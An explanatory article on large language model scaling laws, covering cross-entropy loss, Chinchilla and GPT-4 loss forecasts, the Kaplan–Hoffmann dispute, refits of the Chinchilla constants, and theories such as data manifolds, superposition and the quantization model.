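# Predictable training loss and unpredictable capabilities in large language models

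## What training loss and capabilities are, and how they come apart

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers track its progress with the training loss, a number that measures how poor its predictions are on average. The loss falls as developers make models larger and train them on more text, and it follows such regular curves that they can use small training runs to estimate roughly what the loss of a much larger one will be. It has proved much harder to forecast what the finished model will be able to do and how it will act once people are using it. Some people therefore disagree with others about how well researchers understand language models, depending on whether they focus on the regular curves or on the surprises.

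### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or short numbers. At each position in a passage, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one, and these probabilities add up to one. The passage already contains the correct next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to give that token a higher probability.

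The penalty for a single prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). With logarithms to base 2, the same loss is exactly 2 bits. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 nats. The loss does not depend on how the model spread the rest of its probability over the wrong tokens.

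Developers then average the loss over a corpus, as in the formula that *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) gives for language models. If a model gives four consecutive tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, the losses are 1.39, 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 nats, and the average is 1.70. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a loss of ln V, on any text, for a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 10.8 nats. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the preceding words rarely determine what comes next.

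A model could lower its loss on the training text simply by memorising it. Developers therefore also compute the loss on held-out text that the model did not train on, and call the result test loss or validation loss. People often say "training loss" for both quantities. With large language models this probably does little harm, because they train on most of their text only a few times at most. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. It trained on less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web, and used no source more than about 3.4 times. Keeping test material out of the training data is difficult. Brown, Mann and colleagues tried to remove any overlap between GPT-3's training data and the benchmarks they would test it on, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining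 the model was too expensive.

### Scale and power laws

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens of training text (D) and the compute (C), which is the number of arithmetic operations in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates compute as six operations per parameter for each token processed. By this estimate, training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

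Loss falls with each of these quantities roughly as a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In the basic form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, with compute as the measure of scale,

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that more compute cannot get below, A is a constant, and the exponent α says how quickly returns come. The part of the loss above the floor is the reducible loss. Taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. So if one plots reducible loss against compute on log-log axes, where each step along an axis is a multiplication and not an addition, a power law shows up as a straight line sloping down.

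The exponents in language-model experiments tend to be small, so even a modest reduction in loss takes a large increase in compute. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by only about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million times as much.

Brown and colleagues tested the regularity by training eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each and plotting them with six much smaller ones. Validation loss continued to follow Kaplan and colleagues' power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. However, researchers typically fit such laws while holding the architecture and training data constant, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, and the fitted numbers may differ for another architecture or range of sizes. *From Approximation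 to Emergence* therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model. No theorem guarantees that the trend will continue, and the equations researchers fit to it have changed since 2020.

### Capabilities, behaviours and the stages of training

The curves above describe pretraining, the first, general stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which shapes how the model responds and acts. They train it on examples of the responses they want, or they use reinforcement learning, in which outputs receive a numerical reward and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The assistants that people talk to have been through both stages, but a forecast of pretraining loss covers only the first. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without any post-training.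 They presented each task purely as text, often with ten to a hundred worked examples before the question, a method they called few-shot prompting.

A capability is something a model can do when suitably prompted, and the choice of prompt can change its score considerably. One of Brown and colleagues' tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. The same GPT-3 network got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format that made it clear the answer was a single word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A base model may fail a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs because it cannot produce answers in the required format, even though it gives the right answer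 a higher probability than the wrong one. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

A behaviour, by contrast, is what a model tends to do in use. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities. For example, suppose a system with a bias towards red has to choose the pot with more money in it, and the red pot holds $100 while the blue one holds $101. The system may be able to compare the two numbers and still choose red. In their framework, more of a capability never hurts, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity such as caution about risk. When they pushed models from six families towards either end of several propensities, capabilities and propensities together predicted the models' performance better than either did alone.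 Even a complete forecast of a future model's capabilities would therefore leave out part of what determines how it acts.

### The contrast as Ganguli and colleagues stated it

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that large generative models combine a predictable loss with specific capabilities, inputs and outputs that nobody can predict. In their view, the predictable loss drives investment because developers know roughly what they will get for spending more, while the unpredictability makes the consequences of releasing a model hard to foresee. They made policy proposals on that basis. They based their argument on four features that they thought distinguished these models.

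By "smooth, general capability scaling", Ganguli and colleagues meant that loss on a broad body of text falls predictably with scale, and that lower loss goes along, on average, with better scores on many downstream tasks, which are tests scored separately from the loss. Brown and colleagues had already found that GPT-3's average score over 42 benchmarks rose fairly steadily with model size, though they warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. Ganguli and colleagues also asked language models of increasing size to predict people's film ratings. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 to 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the best specialised system. Extending the curve, they estimated that a language model used in this way would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system.

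They also described specific capabilities that improve abruptly with scale, and their clearest example was three-digit addition in GPT-3. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model managed 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model managed 80%. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, at every size below 6 billion parameters, but reached 60% at 280 billion. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when the parameter count roughly doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

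The GPT-3 addition figures are now out of date. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three-digit addition and measured accuracies between 98.5% and 100%. Their sums involved no carrying, which makes the test easier than GPT-3's, but the improvement is still very large, since GPT-3 models of that size could hardly add at all. The jump in 2020 therefore did not reveal a fixed number of parameters that addition requires. Researchers now test longer numbers, where accuracy depends heavily on how a model is run. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 added correctly to 15 significant digits 98.4% of the time with its reasoning setting at maximum and 76.6% at minimum.

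A jump like GPT-3's can coexist with a smooth loss curve because the loss is an average over many tokens. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where the temperature on a given day is harder to predict than the average for the season because individual data points vary much more than broad averages do. Suppose that one token in a million in a corpus is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a larger model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 0.01 to 0.99. The model has gone from getting almost every sum wrong to getting almost every sum right, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.000005 nats, which is too little to see on a scaling curve.

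The comparison with daily temperatures shows that predictable training loss is compatible with unpredictable capabilities. It is limited, though, because daily temperatures vary around their average, whereas the ability to add appeared and then persisted. Ganguli and colleagues said it was unclear when or why such jumps happen. They had the impression, which they called anecdotal, that jumps occur in only a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

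The examples also need careful interpretation. The GPT-3 series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the data how steep the rise from 8% to 80% was. A capability can also appear abruptly and still be predictable, just as water boils abruptly but at a known temperature. To show that nobody could have forecast the jump, we would need to know what a serious attempt at forecasting would have predicted.

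The other two features have little to do with jumps. Inputs and domains are open-ended. People can give a model any text, so some of its abilities may go unnoticed until somebody tests for them. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues also tested models on a task that they thought no language model should perform, predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Accuracy and bias both rose with model size without a dramatic jump, and the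 ability was a surprise because nobody had looked for it.

Outputs are also open-ended, so a model's response can be hard to predict even when the model and the question are fixed. When asked to say something offensive, an assistant that Ganguli and colleagues were testing instead listed offences by other AI systems, and got some of the details wrong. But they found that the average toxicity of the models' text rose smoothly with model size. As with the loss, the average was predictable even though individual responses were not, and toxicity is something people care about directly.

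In their thesis, "unpredictable" therefore describes three things: a score that jumps between one model size and the next, an ability that nobody tested for, and a single response that could have been different. Evidence against one doesn't necessarily apply to the others, so how well the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable capabilities holds up is a separate question for each. Since 2022, researchers have re-scored the benchmarks, repeated the training runs and tried to forecast results.

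Even if the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable capabilities holds in full, it does not settle whether forecasting a model's average loss counts as understanding the model. Developers could extrapolate the loss curve long before anyone could explain its shape, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why cross-entropy falls as a power law.

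## How accurately training loss can be forecast

Researchers most often forecast training loss with an equation in two variables, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) traces this form to a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) made it widely known. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from giving the model only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

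Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the five constants by training over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the equation to the measured losses, using an error measure that limits the influence of outlying runs, and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08 nats, and the data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16 nats. Adding the floor of 1.69 nats gives a loss of about 1.94 nats.

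### The best loss for a given amount of compute

Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed compute budget C a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) gives

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra. The condition comes out as αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Together with C = 6ND, it fixes how the best model size and the best amount of data grow with the budget:

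N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If N grows in this way, A/N^α falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). B/D^β falls with exactly the same exponent, and so does their sum:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is −0.0952/0.62, or about −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage, because most of it is the floor. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, ten times the compute would lower the total loss by about 0.07 nats, or 4%.

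The same algebra gives the best number of tokens per parameter, which scales with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). This ratio is the same at every scale only if α and β are equal. Even a slight difference makes it change as compute grows, so small errors in the estimated exponents matter a good deal when planning a large run.

This power law in compute holds only for models whose developers split compute optimally between parameters and training tokens. Developers often train a smaller model for longer instead, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. To forecast the loss of a model that departs from this rule, a forecaster needs the full equation in N and D.

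### From small runs to Chinchilla

Some of the trends in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* span more than seven orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 later extended the compute trend by two more. This is good evidence that loss changes regularly with scale, but weaker evidence that it can be forecast, since the stricter test is to commit to a prediction before training the model.

Hoffmann and colleagues used small training runs to estimate the best model size for the compute budget of DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the model size to find the size with the lowest loss. The largest budget in that set was 3 × 10²¹ operations, while Gopher had used 5.76 × 10²³, about 190 times as many. Extrapolating to Gopher's budget by several methods, they concluded that the best model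 would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters, which meant Gopher was far too large. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every subset of the Pile, a varied collection of text, and scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. The prediction that a much smaller model would do better was correct, and it went against the practice of the time. But a method can correctly predict which model will be better and still get the actual loss wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only two comparable runs at large scale and none in between. They changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and that change alone lowers loss. And because Chinchilla saw four times as much text as Gopher, they warned that more of the test material might have leaked into its training data.

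### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's loss. Tuning such a large run by trial and error was impractical, so OpenAI had built training software and optimisation methods that behaved predictably across scales. To check them, it fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant, to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of the run's partial results.

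OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training set. It chose a loss because losses tend to be less noisy than other measures. In the published plot, GPT-4 lies on the curve that OpenAI had fitted to smaller models, and OpenAI called the prediction highly accurate.

This is still an impressive result, because the gap in compute is so large. But outsiders can't check it, because OpenAI gave no figure for the error and withheld the model's size, its training compute and the make-up of its data. It also reported only one large run, on one kind of text.

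The second forecast was of coding ability, which OpenAI measured with HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. Here the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems, and found that the size of this average fell roughly as a power law in compute:

−(mean of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

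The α here is unrelated to the one in the loss equation. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 1% to 2% in the share of attempts that solve a problem counts as much as an increase from 50% to 100%, so progress can show up long before a model is reliable.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished, using only information from before training began. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which the report plots. Forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

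OpenAI forecast pass rates only for problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The method could therefore predict how an ability would improve when small models already showed some of it, but it had no data to extrapolate from when they showed none. People worry most about surprises in the latter case. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, even when the average over a group improves.

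OpenAI's third example was a capability it considered hard to predict. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about someone who took a bet and has to judge whether the decision was right. The answer depends on the odds the person faced, so a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad one even if the person wins. Accuracy fell with size among OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI reported no forecast for this task, and extending the trend from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

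Hindsight Neglect is an unusual task because the contest looked for this kind of decline. But the reversal happened in the same training run whose loss OpenAI had forecast so well, and it was not visible in the loss curve. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large runs. A section below covers later attempts to forecast task scores.

### Extrapolation tests with published data

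Researchers with fewer resources have tested extrapolation by leaving the largest runs out of the fit. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, did this with Hoffmann and colleagues' data. When they fitted the standard equation to runs at every compute budget, it described all of them well, including the largest. They then fitted it only to lower-compute runs and used it to predict the losses of higher-compute ones, the largest of which used 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predictions were less accurate, and they worsened as the gap in compute grew.

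The gap was about 10,000-fold for GPT-4, which seems to conflict with this result, but OpenAI had an easier task. It followed one series of models, all trained by one recipe, along a single axis. Li and Maddison tested whether the equation predicted the right loss for many different ways of dividing compute between size and data.

They also proposed a replacement that calculates the average course of a simplified training process. Unlike the standard equation, it accounts for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates. The replacement predicted losses more accurately than the standard equation at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs they fitted it to. But their largest runs used about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and Gopher used nearly 10,000 times as many, so the advantage has not yet been tested at the scale of a commercial model.

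Caballero and colleagues instead made the equation more flexible, so that the straight line on log-log axes can bend. Their equation can also describe losses that rise again, for example when a model overfits its data or when a setting is too high. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than the standard equation across a varied set of tasks and architectures. However, it has more constants to estimate, and a bend entirely beyond the fitted runs would presumably still be hard to anticipate.

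### The dispute over model size and data

The two best-known studies of scaling gave developers contradictory advice. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.73 in the first study and about C^0.5 in the second, a difference that becomes very large over several orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues' advice is the main reason that the models of 2020 and 2021 were so large for the amount of text they were trained on.

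Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule and number of tokens for all their models, and had treated losses partway through a run as the final losses of shorter runs. But a model that stops partway, while its learning rate is still high, has a worse loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. Short runs therefore looked less effective than they were, and larger models looked like the better use of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the best loss for each amount of compute follows a slightly curved line, so a fit to very small models has a different slope from a fit to larger ones.

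Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommended model size against Kaplan and colleagues' by training a model close to each, using 10²¹ operations per model. The model close to their own recommendation, with 2.80 billion parameters, finished with a lower loss than the one close to Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation, with 4.74 billion.

Two papers from 2024, both summarised in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), found further causes of the discrepancy between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues) traced it to choices such as which parameters to count, how long to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune settings separately at each scale. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song) also concluded that experiments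 with small models had produced it.

The method of counting parameters matters most for small models. Every language model has a table that turns tokens into numbers and another that turns its final numbers into scores for each token. These tables grow with the vocabulary, so they hold most of the parameters when the rest of the network is tiny. In the smallest model that Lourie and colleagues trained, the output table accounts for about 3.2 million of 3.5 million parameters by their method of counting. In their largest, with 270 million, it accounts for about a fifth. Including or excluding such a table can therefore change the apparent size of a small model several times over while hardly affecting a large one, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

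### Refitting the Chinchilla data

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their equation were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the equation implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods implied about 20, and Chinchilla was trained with about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published graph, reading each model's size and compute from its point's position and its loss from the point's colour.

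They found two mistakes. The published β of 0.28 was rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a run with 10¹¹ tokens. More seriously, Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the search for the best constants stopped before it had converged. The original team confirmed this.

The same mistake explains why the published uncertainty was so small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original study probably used fewer than 500.

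The table compares the constants, using their original, unrounded values. It includes a fit from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) to models trained on C4, a different collection of web text. That fit forces the two exponents to be equal. The last two columns are calculated from the constants.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Reducible loss removed by 10× compute | Best tokens per parameter |
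|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 30% | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 34% | about 20 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 521 | 0.353 | 1,488 | 0.353 | 33% | about 20 |

Reducible loss falls at a similar rate in all three. The other quantities are much less certain. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the constant B at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293.

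For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the unrounded original constants give a loss of 1.92 nats and the corrected ones give 1.97. This difference of 0.05 nats is less than 3% of the loss, but it is larger than the 0.03 nats that separate Gopher and Chinchilla under the corrected equation. The two fits differ proportionally more in how much loss further scaling could remove. The original constants put 0.23 nats above the floor, and the corrected ones put 0.16 there, about a third less.

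The best model size for a given amount of compute is even less certain than the loss, because loss changes little with size near the optimum. Under the corrected constants, a 40-billion-parameter model trained with Chinchilla's compute would have a loss only about 0.004 nats higher than Chinchilla's. Small measurement errors can therefore shift the estimated best size a long way, but choosing a somewhat wrong size raises the loss very little.

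### Tuning small models, and how far they can take a forecast

All these fits assume that each small model performs about as well as a model of its size can. That depends on its hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Lourie and colleagues asked how much tuning of these settings a reliable scaling law needs. They fitted the standard equation to models with between 4 and 34 million parameters, then tested it on a model with about 268 million. For each size, they trained models with random combinations of settings and kept the best results.

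Tuning with 4 combinations per model size revealed no scaling law, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one reliably. A law was clear at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 combinations gave an accurate one. Other choices mattered less. Six different ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law once the tuning was thorough. A recognisable law also appeared without lowering the learning rate at the end of training, although lowering it cut the error on the largest model by 98%.

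Small models need more tuning than large ones because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, four random tries have about a 28% chance of including a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A researcher who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to underestimate how well the smallest models can perform, which gives the fitted line the wrong slope.

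Thorough tuning is practical at small sizes because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. But even with thorough tuning, extrapolation has limits. Lourie and colleagues made several independent estimates of the scaling law, each from 128 runs at each of four sizes. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged further out, mostly because they implied very different floors for the loss. The floor is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are so far above it.

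Assumptions about the loss floor can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place a normalisation step that keeps the network's internal numbers within a steady range. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. When they let each design have its own floor, the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better. When they assumed a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they preferred pre-norm because it did better in the range they had measured and was easier to tune.

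### What must stay fixed

A loss forecast applies to the recipe used in the small runs, and the most important part of that recipe is the data. The floor depends on how predictable the text is, and loss per token also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. The constants for one dataset do not carry over to another, so *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* had to fit new ones for C4. Some features seem more general. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on C4 and on computer code, the exponent for the best model size was 0.50 and 0.53, close to their main result.

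Their runs also never made more than one pass through the training text, so the fit does not cover a developer who runs short of text and repeats it. It also does not cover training on far too little text for the model's size. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute.

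For a forecast to hold, the architecture and training method also have to stay the same. Diffusion language models generate text by a different process from next-token prediction. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that their losses follow the same equation with similar exponents, but that the best use of compute involves 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than under Chinchilla's rule and a correspondingly smaller model.

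Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that this pattern arises because current language models all share the same exponents. In their account, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −1/6, while the multiplying constants depend on the data and the architecture. An exponent of −1/6 means that ten times the compute removes about 32% of the reducible loss, in line with the fits above. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and the next section covers the theory. Even if they are right, developers would still have to remeasure the constants whenever they changed the training recipe.

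Finally, the small and large models have to be tuned equally well. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) explains that an equation in both model size (N) and amount of data (D) needs near-optimal runs across the whole grid of N and D, whereas a curve in compute alone needs them only along one line. If the small models are well tuned and the large one is not, the large model's loss will be higher than forecast. If the small models are badly tuned, the forecast itself will be wrong, and the error may not show until the large run.

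## Why loss falls smoothly, and what the theories leave unexplained

The fitted equations do not explain why loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent. Researchers have proposed several theories, which differ on what happens inside a model as it grows. In some, everything the model does gets slightly better, while in one theory, the quantization model, growth adds whole skills one at a time.

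### Finer divisions of a data manifold

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose a geometric explanation. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The points lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, the data manifold, much as towns lie on the two-dimensional surface of a three-dimensional planet. Sharma and Kaplan propose that a larger network uses its extra parameters to divide this surface into smaller regions, and that the loss depends on the size of the regions.

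Suppose the manifold is a cube in d dimensions with sides of length 1, and the network divides it into small cubes with sides of length s. That takes N = s^(−d) small cubes, with roughly one parameter for each. If the network approximates the right answer inside each cube with a straight-line function, it misses the curvature, which gives an error proportional to s². The squared error is then proportional to s⁴. Cross-entropy above its floor, E, behaves in the same way when errors are small. Since s = N^(−1/d),

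L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the sides of the cubes cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters, or about 10¹⁵ times as many if the manifold has 50 dimensions. A manifold with many dimensions would therefore explain both why the exponents are small and why the trend continues over such a long range.

Sharma and Kaplan checked this by training small networks to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled. The dimension they measured inside the trained networks was close to 4/α, as the theory requires, and the same was true of a simple image classifier. The match was worse for language models. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a version of GPT-2. This doesn't contradict the theory outright, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, and loss can fall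 faster if the data have a simple structure. But Sharma and Kaplan could not explain the gap, and their measurement method becomes less reliable above about 20 dimensions.

A better estimate of the exponent widens the gap. The 0.076 figure comes from an equation with no loss floor, but the theory concerns the loss above the floor. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, which has a floor, gives α = 0.348, so 4/α is only about 11.5.

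*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces the exponents for model size and data to the dimension of the manifold. In its experiments, merging a dataset's categories into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, which suggests that the networks were mostly learning the structure of the inputs. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov point out that text, as a sequence of separate tokens, has no obvious manifold, so the explanation seems not to apply to it.

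### Features that share directions

Another account concerns a model's width, which is how many numbers it uses internally to represent each token. A language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens and a width of a few thousand at most. It can still represent every token, and more abstract features too, if their directions partly overlap, which researchers call superposition.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a toy network to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. Some features occurred more often than others, and a training setting controlled how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest. The loss was then roughly the total frequency of the ignored features, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies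 did.

With heavy overlap, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. This loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in m dimensions they average 1/m. Two such vectors pointing in unrelated directions therefore have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference, whatever the features are.

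Liu and colleagues studied four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that the overlaps between token vectors in the output table fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. Loss also fell as a power of width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted value of 1.

This is encouraging, but the toy network has no transformer layers, which do most of the processing in a language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore cautions that measurements of the output table don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier model that gives the same exponent without interference. In that model, many parameters do the same job with independent noise, and averaging over more of them cuts the error as 1/m. They think it applies mainly to networks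 with more parameters than their data require, but it means an exponent near 1 is not enough to establish interference as the cause.

### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to explain smooth loss and sudden capabilities together. They conjecture that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, such as the ability to retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. In their account, a model has either learned a given skill or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful skills first. They also assume that the frequencies at which the skills are needed for prediction follow a power law.

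Let skill k be the k-th most frequently needed, and let the share of predictions that need it be

p_k = k^(−(α+1))/Z

where Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. To keep things simple, suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill. The loss on that prediction is b if the model lacks the skill and a if it has it. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

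L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the integral of k^(−(α+1))/Z from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/(αZ). So

L_n − a ≈ (b − a)/(αZ) × n^(−α)

The loss has a floor of a, and the part above the floor falls as a power of n, the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). Michaud and colleagues also tried assumptions other than a and b being the same for every skill, and still got exact or approximate power laws.

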